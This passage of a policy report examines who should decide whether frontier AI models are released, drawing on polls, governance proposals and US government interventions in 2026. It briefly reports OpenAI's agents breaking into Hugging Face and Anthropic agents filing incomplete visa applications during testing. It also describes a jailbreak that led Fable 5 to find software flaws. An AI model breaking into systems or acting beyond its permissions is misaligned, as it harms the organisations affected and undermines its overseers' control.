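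The committee would also be far removed from citizens. A voter chooses a parliament, which supports a government, which appoints a minister, who instructs a delegate, who relies on a technical staff. Each step weakens the voter's influence. The committee might still be highly accountable to the wrong people, as Buchanan and Keohane say of the World Bank, which has traditionally answered to its biggest donors. Opening its meetings to the public would help, but delegates who bargain in public tend to take aggressive positions for audiences at home, and details of how a model can make a weapon can't be published.

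Distance and the lack of elections may matter less if the committee prevents harms that nobody else can. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of fair negotiation. It also argues that countries are not yet interdependent enough for justice to require a common legal order that holds much of their sovereignty. A model that could kill people in every country would be an unusually strong counterexample, though it would justify giving up sovereignty only over such models.

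### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement on superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". These conditions cover both accuracy and legitimacy, and the ban would apply well before any release.

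The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures on the petition soon afterwards, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and prominent people on both the left and the right. The coalition is impressive, but people choose whether to sign a petition, so the number of signatures doesn't show how much of the public agrees.

The statement is a single sentence and does not specify who would decide when its conditions are met. To measure scientific consensus, someone would first have to choose the scientists. A panel of AI researchers would include many who work for developers, while a broader panel would include biologists and security experts who know less about how models behave. The panel would then need a precise question, such as how likely a particular project is to cause a catastrophe. The ban could stay in place until nine out of ten members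 put that probability below one in 10,000.

Scientists are far from such a consensus. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A later consensus would still deserve some suspicion if everyone had relied on the same few tests.

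"Strong public buy-in" is vaguer still. It could mean a majority in a poll, a referendum or votes in national parliaments. A worldwide average would let a few populous countries outvote the rest, while requiring a majority in every country would restore the veto. One workable rule might be to ask the same question in many countries, require about two-thirds support overall and a majority in most of them, and repeat the poll a year later to check that support had lasted. Critics could fairly say a technology might never pass both tests. The signatories' best reply is that those who want to put everyone at risk should have to persuade the public first.

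### What the public wants

Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows down. The four-in-five figure closely matches the result of a Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025. Made to choose, about 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if progress slowed, and 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. But the question combined safety with data security, so someone who worried only about privacy would have given the same answer as someone who feared extinction.

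The Future of Life Institute ran a more specific poll of 2,000 American adults just before it launched the statement. According to figures quoted in a comment below plex's post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it had been proven safe or should never be built, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Because a campaigning organisation commissioned the poll, its wording deserves more scrutiny than Gallup's, but the two polls' results are broadly consistent.

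Opinion in Britain is similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Almost nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This shows support for a recall power, but not whether people also want officials to approve products in advance.

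Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) comes closest to asking who should decide. It surveyed more than 28,000 people in 25 countries in early 2025 and asked whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Most people elsewhere would probably not see a decision as legitimate if the United States or China, which have the strongest developers, made it for everyone. These surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed people's minds.

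Most people who answer a poll have spent only a few seconds on a question they know little about. A deliberative poll tries to correct for this by surveying a random sample of the public, giving them balanced briefings and time to question experts in small groups, and then surveying them again. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one in 2023 on how chatbots should behave, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew what they were talking to. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 citizens, chosen by lot, for three weekends to discuss Europe's AI policy. Neither group had to decide whether to release a particular model.

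An assembly probably shouldn't decide on individual models, since it would take months to organise and its members couldn't judge the results of a cyberattack test much better than other lay people. It could do more good by deciding in advance how much risk is worth taking. The limit q < B/(B + L) in the previous section depends on how people value the possible benefits and losses. Citizens could debate those values, and specialists could then estimate whether a model's risk q is below the limit.

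Consultations run by companies are a weaker form of participation because the company chooses the question and can ignore the answer. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* notes that such efforts tend to favour structured, orderly discussion, and argues that people must also be able to challenge a company's decisions in public. For example, a citizen asked about a chatbot's tone may want to discuss whether the company should release it at all.

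### The case against a wider say

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't respond to any real need for legitimacy, and that it duplicates existing institutions. He also argues that participation uses up resources, which creates injustices of its own, and that the demand is morally short-sighted, because popular participation can overlook important problems. Finally, he considers participation the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices its supporters care about.

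Several of these are strong objections to a public vote on every release. People with two jobs don't have time to read risk reports, so open meetings would mostly attract the well-off and the well-organised. Legislatures and regulators already exist to spare citizens this work. The objection about legitimacy is weaker when a product might kill people who never chose to use it, and the objection about duplication is weaker in a country with no licensing law to duplicate.

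Himmelreich doesn't want to leave AI to the companies, however. He proposes making the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic. A licensing agency that published its reasons and answered to parliament would fit his view better than a citizens' assembly. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identifying eight plausible-seeming arguments that they consider misconceptions. The two sides may be closer on release decisions than their titles suggest, since an accountable agency would be a form of democratic control.

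Some argue that the people who understand a model should decide whether to release it. The philosopher David Estlund objects to this kind of argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008), asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing how likely a disaster is does not give a scientist the right to choose how much danger other people should live with. In practice, estimating a risk and deciding whether it is acceptable are hard to separate, because experts make value judgements when they choose which dangers to test for and how much evidence is enough. This is a good reason to make them explain those choices in public, but not to let the public overrule a test result.

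People who would be harmed by a delay also have a claim to a say. A patient with an incurable disease might accept much more risk than a healthy voter would from a model that could find a treatment. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration because its slow approvals kept experimental drugs from dying people. The agency later gave patients earlier access, and in 1992 it introduced faster approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A body that decides on AI releases should hear from such patients too. But someone who takes an experimental drug mostly risks her own life, while a dangerous model would also endanger the lives of people who had not agreed to the risk.

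### Shares instead of votes

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would spread ownership of the developers around the world instead of creating a new authority over them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. One or more companies would develop it, with five conditions in place:

1. The companies encourage investors from many countries to buy shares.
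2. Governments reduce the risk that a state will seize the companies.
3. The companies strengthen their internal governance.
4. A government sets rules for responsible development, or works with the companies in a partnership.
5. States add whatever international agreements are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom thinks this model would be more inclusive, practical and compatible with people's incentives than well-known alternatives based on the Manhattan Project, the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite organisation Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. *Open Global Investment*, a summary on LessWrong, also reports his argument that property rights are familiar and well tested, whereas nobody knows how a newly designed authority would behave. Bostrom calls the present arrangement an imperfect and partial version of the model, and says he offers the model for comparison, without a high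 level of conviction.

The arithmetic of the previous section supports part of his idea. A developer takes too much risk when its owners receive a larger share of the benefit than of the loss. If everyone in the world owned an equal share of the developer, the owners would be the people who stood to suffer, and their limit on risk would match society's. They would still have to tell the directors to count all their losses, because a board that looked only at profits would ignore a pandemic that hurt the owners but not the company's sales.

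Share ownership is very unequal. Anthropic's shares first sold for $83, which is about four weeks' income for someone living on the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. Votes are normally proportional to shares held, so one fund manager could outvote a whole country of small investors. Shareholders elect directors but rarely vote on a particular product, and they may find out about a release on the same day as everyone else.

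Governments could make ownership more equal by buying shares for their citizens. A fund that held shares for everyone in Kenya would give them part of the profits and perhaps some influence over the board. But it could also give the Kenyan government a financial reason to want a release that endangered its own hospitals. Bostrom's fourth condition, a government that sets safety rules, would still be necessary, and that would most likely be the American government.

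## What happened when the US government intervened in releases in 2026?

The US government took control of AI release decisions within about two months in the summer of 2026, without a new law from Congress. It created a review process with secret rules, forced two Anthropic models off the market for nearly three weeks and got OpenAI to hold back a third model. These events are the best evidence so far of how a national government behaves once it starts deciding which models are released.

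### Executive Order 14409

A May draft of President Trump's executive order gave the government 90 days to review a new model, but he postponed the signing a few hours before the ceremony, according to Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. He said he didn't want the government to slow down innovation. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, gave the government 30 days instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

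Section 3 of the order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", which the director of the NSA would use to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, the agencies had to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to such models "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Officials would help the developer select these companies, which would get access before the public.

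The order covers a model only if it is skilled at hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers.

The order's text, as printed in the Federal Register, is narrower than the ban on AI model licences that many people describe. Section 3 states that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials can't use that section as the legal basis for a licence. A later clause preserves "the authority granted by law" to every agency. Departments therefore kept any licensing powers they already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

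On paper, the order only let officials test models, and only with the developer's consent. It has no rule for what happens if they find something alarming on day 29. It also includes the standard executive-order clause that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity", so a developer still waiting on day 45 could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks, and that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal computer systems could attract attackers.

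Lawyers doubted from the start that the arrangement would stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described it as a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications".

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that "until further notice" the company must apply for a licence before exporting "the Mythos or Fable models to any destination worldwide" or providing them to any foreign person anywhere (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to the Miami Herald.

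Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The government uses it to tell one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules don't restrict. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls both to AI models and to providing access to them.

Lutnick's letter required a licence and did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. It did so because of a rule about "deemed exports". Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The licence requirement therefore covered a French engineer in Chicago as well as one in Paris, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have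 been enough, because Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of every user of a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Access to the models returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex to his new letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his stated reason, an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong people.

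Some accounts of these weeks, including the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, confuse two models named Mythos. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners in April, while Mythos 5 came out in June alongside Fable 5. Officials acted three days after the June launch, but the confusion could lead readers to conclude that they watched a dangerous model for two months before acting.

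### The evidence behind the letter

The government has never published its evidence. Reuters obtained the letter, and *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relayed Reuters' account of the stated reason, which was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. That concern applies to any model good at hacking and does not explain what had changed since Tuesday.

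In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak of Fable 5, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company said it had checked that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without a jailbreak. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

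The demonstration apparently came from Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and does some of the security work on them. According to the interviewer in Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, independent researchers who analysed Amazon's report concluded that it fell short of the worst case, a full jailbreak that produces working attack code. Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought Amazon had done nothing wrong by doing the research, but he objected to how officials had interpreted it.

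Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but the researchers' conclusion supports the company's position. The government may also have had secret intelligence, such as signs that a foreign service was already using Fable 5. Based on the published facts alone, officials appear to have overreacted to a modest finding about a serious type of risk.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the restrictions and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The agencies that know most about hacking therefore had no formal chance to correct a misreading.

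Officials had seen Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had approved the release. The Decoder reported only that officials had raised no objection, which is perhaps the safer account because there was no formal approval to give. On either account, Anthropic could rely on the government's earlier view for less than a week.

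It is also unclear what Anthropic did to get the models back. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentioned "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but gave no details. If the commitment covers future releases, an order about one jailbreak gave officials influence over models that nobody had tested yet.

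### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on the same day, 26 June. It had planned to open the model to everyone but gave it only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had done it at the government's request. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the recipients as government-approved and said a new regime was beginning in which the government controls frontier releases.

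The request was not based on any published order or licence. Altman had told his staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. Later press reports described the White House as choosing who received the model, but a White House official denied that it grants approvals. OpenAI announced, more vaguely, that it had shared the participants' names with the government, which could mean anything from informing officials as a courtesy to letting them veto each name.

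According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. That term isn't really accurate, because the government doesn't grant approvals. OpenAI was legally free to ignore the request, but it had just seen its main competitor lose a flagship product in one evening.

### A framework that the public cannot read

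The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A few days earlier, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, had listed basic questions that were still unsettled, including what counts as a frontier model and whether the process was truly voluntary.

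The largest developers know more about the review framework than other developers do. Officials discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Stan (2026) found in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. OpenAI can design its tests and launch date around the rules, but a start-up training a model whose weights it plans to publish can only guess whether they apply. The harm may be small if the review covers only top-tier American models, as Politico's sources said, but the start-up cannot confirm that.

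By early September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right had called for publication of the AI framework, and several agencies faced a lawsuit over its secrecy. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported the suit and criticism from Protect Democracy, a non-profit group. In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the text, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The framework was still secret when Conner wrote about it on 13 October, and the government is not known to have published it since.

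Meanwhile, at least some models went through the process. Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted Astra and that the review had been "productive". But CBS News pointed out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether one took place. Zvi's *AI #195* noted that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn, but outsiders have no way of knowing what officials thought of either model.

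The Commerce Department's testing centre, until recently named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used to publish assessments of models. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop. The centre also has no permanent director. It hired one in April and dismissed that person within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. These details come from N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Mexican outlet's version of an Associated Press report. Two former officials also told the AP that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and attention.

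### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the White House Accord, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The task force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

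At its first meeting, in mid-October, the task force adopted a charter and commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study risks. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists the study's three areas as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and the control and accountability of models. The study is much broader than the June order, whose only test was of hacking ability.

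Clayton has so far shown more interest in what happens after an accident than in approving releases. He said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His main example was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department during testing. He is considering a duty to report such incidents and wants the government to know about each advance without "holding people back". When the task force met the accord's signatories on 3 December, the published results were dates for the companies' own controls and a reassurance that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA. There was no announcement of a licensing system or of published rules for reviewing releases.

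### How good was it as an approval process?

When it complied with the June letter, Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, and asks whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could find out how the review works. The table applies similar tests to each of the summer's interventions.

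| | Review framework | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 letter | GPT-5.6 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order, with no power to compel | Export control law, in a new use | A request |
| Published criteria | None | None | None |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days | None | None, but ended in about two weeks |
| Reasons | No duty to give any | Foreign military use, without details | None published |
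| Appeal | None | Licence application, with little court review | None |
| Equal treatment | Reportedly top American models only | One company | One company |

The letter's legal basis is open to dispute. Lutnick relied on a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that covers emerging technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department had never used that part in this way. Under the Act, an interagency process identifies such technologies, and the Commerce Secretary can impose interim controls by informing a company that it needs a licence. Kessler's view that no review was necessary presumably rests on that power. A critic could answer that interim controls are meant for technologies the process has already identified.

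Access to a hosted model is also hard to classify as an export, because the weights never leave the developer's computers. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote use of controlled technology under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. The bill did not become law that year. Six days after the letter, Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district is in Silicon Valley, questioned the new use of export law in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). No court is known to have ruled on the matter before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

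If someone had sued, they probably could not have relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency, because the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from it. Congress wrote that exemption for decisions about selling missile parts and advanced chips abroad. It removes much of the protection a company would expect when the government takes a consumer product off the market. Anthropic could have applied for a licence or argued that the order was unconstitutional, but it had too little information to contest the technical finding.

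The deadline in the executive order is better than nothing, but De Mooy argues that GPT-5.6 showed how little it settles, since outsiders don't know when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it ends. She wants developers to be free to release a model at the end of the period unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why.

Equal treatment is the hardest test to apply because the government dealt with so few models. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5, as Anthropic claimed, officials restricted one product and left an equivalent one on sale. They may have had a good reason, such as a fear that the same jailbreak would unlock more of Fable 5's abilities, which were greater than GPT-5.5's. A written decision would have let people judge whether the difference in treatment was justified.

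### In the government's defence

The government can reply that a normal regulatory process would have been far too slow. A rule with public notice and comment often takes more than a year, while attackers could exploit a jailbreak within hours. Lutnick's letter took effect on the evening he sent it. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass also pointed to the government's speed when Semafor asked about the effect on companies, and both sets of restrictions ended within three weeks. The need for speed is a good argument for emergency powers but a weaker one for withholding reasons, because officials could have acted on Friday night and published an explanation a week later.

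There are also reasons for secrecy. If the NSA published its hacking benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign spies would learn which abilities the agency considered valuable and how well it could measure them. The columnist in Semafor says the framework's main use may be to give the government a head start on upcoming AI capabilities, for both attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. But he suspects there is not much to hide yet, because nobody really knows how to certify a model as safe.

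De Mooy argues that the government can keep its methods secret and still publish its thresholds. Export rules for encryption did this for decades. Exporters could look up the key length, in bits, at which a product needed a licence, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. As she acknowledges, AI has no measure as precise as key length, and computing power is only a rough substitute. But officials could still name the types of ability that trigger a review, and reveal how many models they had examined and how long the reviews took, without helping an attacker.

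The underlying concern was serious too. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face weeks after the June letter. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted similarly.

### Political favour

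Conner, who later wrote about the framework's open questions, makes that concession in a harsh article. He argues that the steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single one created it, because every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses a "voluntary" request. He worries most about who holds the power. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected from the first day that the export order was part of the same campaign.

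The evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic is mixed. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration but had to limit a model two weeks later, so the government wasn't simply punishing an enemy. However, it made a request to OpenAI but threatened to prosecute Anthropic. Timing alone may explain the difference, since a request can delay a launch but a model already on sale has to be withdrawn. In *Locked Down*, Leicht calls the government's moves "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and blames hurried improvisation. He still expects the state to want more control over time.

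An informal system is open to abuse even if nobody has abused it yet. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had approved access by August, and the government has never published how it chose them. In Conner's hypothetical examples, officials give a new model to the Republican Party's national committee before an election but refuse it to the Democrats', or they delay one company's release while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. But a bank denied early access to a model that could find flaws in its software has a real grievance, and it can't currently find out whether officials rejected it, overlooked it or weren't the ones deciding.

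### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it especially hard for the government to stop speech in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. Requiring government approval before an AI model is released resembles prior restraint if releasing a model counts as speech.

The closest precedent also concerns export controls. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges held that source code could be protected speech. It found the licensing rules unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion, appeals had no firm time limit and no court could review a refusal. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the decision doesn't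 bind anyone. Still, the defects the panel found look rather like the ones in the table.

A model's weights have a weaker claim to protection than Bernstein's code, because programmers read source code to learn ideas from each other, and nobody reads billions of numbers that way. The algorithms a developer writes and the text a person produces with a model's help probably have more protection. Courts also allow more regulation of what a program does than of what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted the unlocking. For the same reason, courts would probably uphold a rule about a model's ability to hack, as long as the rule had clear standards and allowed prompt review by a court.

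Informal pressure may be easier to challenge in court. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and mentioned possible prosecution. The Supreme Court still held that this was unconstitutional censorship. OpenAI could have made a similar complaint about the request to limit GPT-5.6, although officials were apparently worried about cyberattacks rather than any opinion.

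The free speech objection would become much stronger if the government made approval depend on a model's political answers. Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI", and Conner can easily imagine officials secretly requiring developers to change a model's content before release. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a developer that wanted its next model approved quickly might be reluctant to disclose such a demand.

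### Countries outside the process

Lutnick's licence requirement applied to "any destination worldwide", with no exception for allies in the quoted text. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users still lost access to the model overnight. There is no public sign that the US government consulted Britain or any other government first.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the question of who may use these models is moving more broadly from open politics into national security. Foreigners have even less influence over national security decisions than over ordinary American regulation, because much of the process is classified. The June order gives the US government access to a new model before any other partner, and Conner notes that the framework may or may not prevent developers from sharing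 models with foreign governments. An allied government that wants to prepare its hospitals for a new hacking tool would need to know whether such sharing is allowed.

Other countries can respond by switching to models from outside the US. Five Democratic senators warned in August that companies and governments might "hedge by adopting Chinese or other foreign models" if American ones could become unavailable without notice, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Many of the Chinese alternatives have open weights. A hospital in Nairobi that switched to one of these would no longer risk losing access because of a letter from the Commerce Department, but nobody could recall the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

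## What would a lawful national approval process look like?

Most complaints about the US government's interventions in the summer of 2026 were about procedure, and Congress could address them in a single statute. The statute could name an agency, require it to publish its criteria, meet a deadline and give written reasons, and provide for a quick appeal. It is less clear that such an agency would make good decisions, because approval has worked better for some products than for others.

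### Laws already in force

China has the closest thing to a working approval regime. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers almost any chatbot. The company does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. That office runs its own tests and passes the file to headquarters in Beijing.

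A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 sets the pass marks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should. The 5% limit is sensible, since otherwise a company could pass by making its model refuse everything.

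The regulator counted 302 services that had completed the process by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. A government can evidently approve AI services in large numbers. But most of the 31 risks are about content, such as challenges to socialist values, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The pass marks don't measure whether a model can break into a hospital's network. The measures also exempt research and internal use, and because they regulate services, they don't clearly stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. So we can learn little from China's experience about how well an agency could judge catastrophic risks.

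The European Union has no approval stage for general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. If the European Commission has concerns about a model, it can demand documents and evaluate the model, with or without outside experts. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

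Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. These are strong powers over a hosted model, but the Commission can use them only once the model is on the market.

The American state laws mainly require disclosure. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, a large developer in California must write, publish and follow a framework for managing severe risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety protocols and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois requires published safety plans and, from 2028, annual audits. None of these laws requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model.

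California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. According to another California Assembly analysis, the bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a new state agency to oversee their development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed the following year is less prescriptive and lets companies fill in many of the requirements as they establish best practices, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

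### A standards body paid for by the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a proposal for the United States. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses people who work in the industry, and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its members fund it through fees, as Constellation Research explains in *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

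The board of the AI body would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would need a lot of money to hire excellent engineers and pay for large-scale testing, and most of it would probably come from industry. It would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks. Models that scored below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

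At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market, whether it was open or closed and wherever it came from. Hassabis also wants the body to develop tests that developers haven't seen, so they can't train their models to pass them.

He adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". This might solve the antitrust problem that developers would face if they agreed to slow down on their own, but only if Congress gave the body that power and a federal agency supervised its use. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that a slowdown was necessary. If the companies paying for the body also dominated its board, they could use a slowdown to protect their lead.

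Hassabis told Axios he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the idea gained significant support within a week. But the White House Accord in September left each company to hire its own auditor instead.

### An aviation authority for AI

Amodei had made a rival proposal in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed badly. He therefore wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block or reverse a release. Qualified third parties would test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could work for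 the government or for private organisations that it authorises and inspects.

The two proposals differ less than their names suggest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said Amodei's agency could block releases from its first day, while Hassabis's body would start out voluntary. But Hassabis's body would eventually have to approve every frontier model before release. Under Amodei's plan, a developer could release a model without waiting for approval unless the government objected. The FAA itself works more like Hassabis's final stage, because an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it.

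Anthropic (2026) published the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and which either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An independent evaluator would regularly review each developer's assessment of its risks. The agency could act in four situations:

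1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
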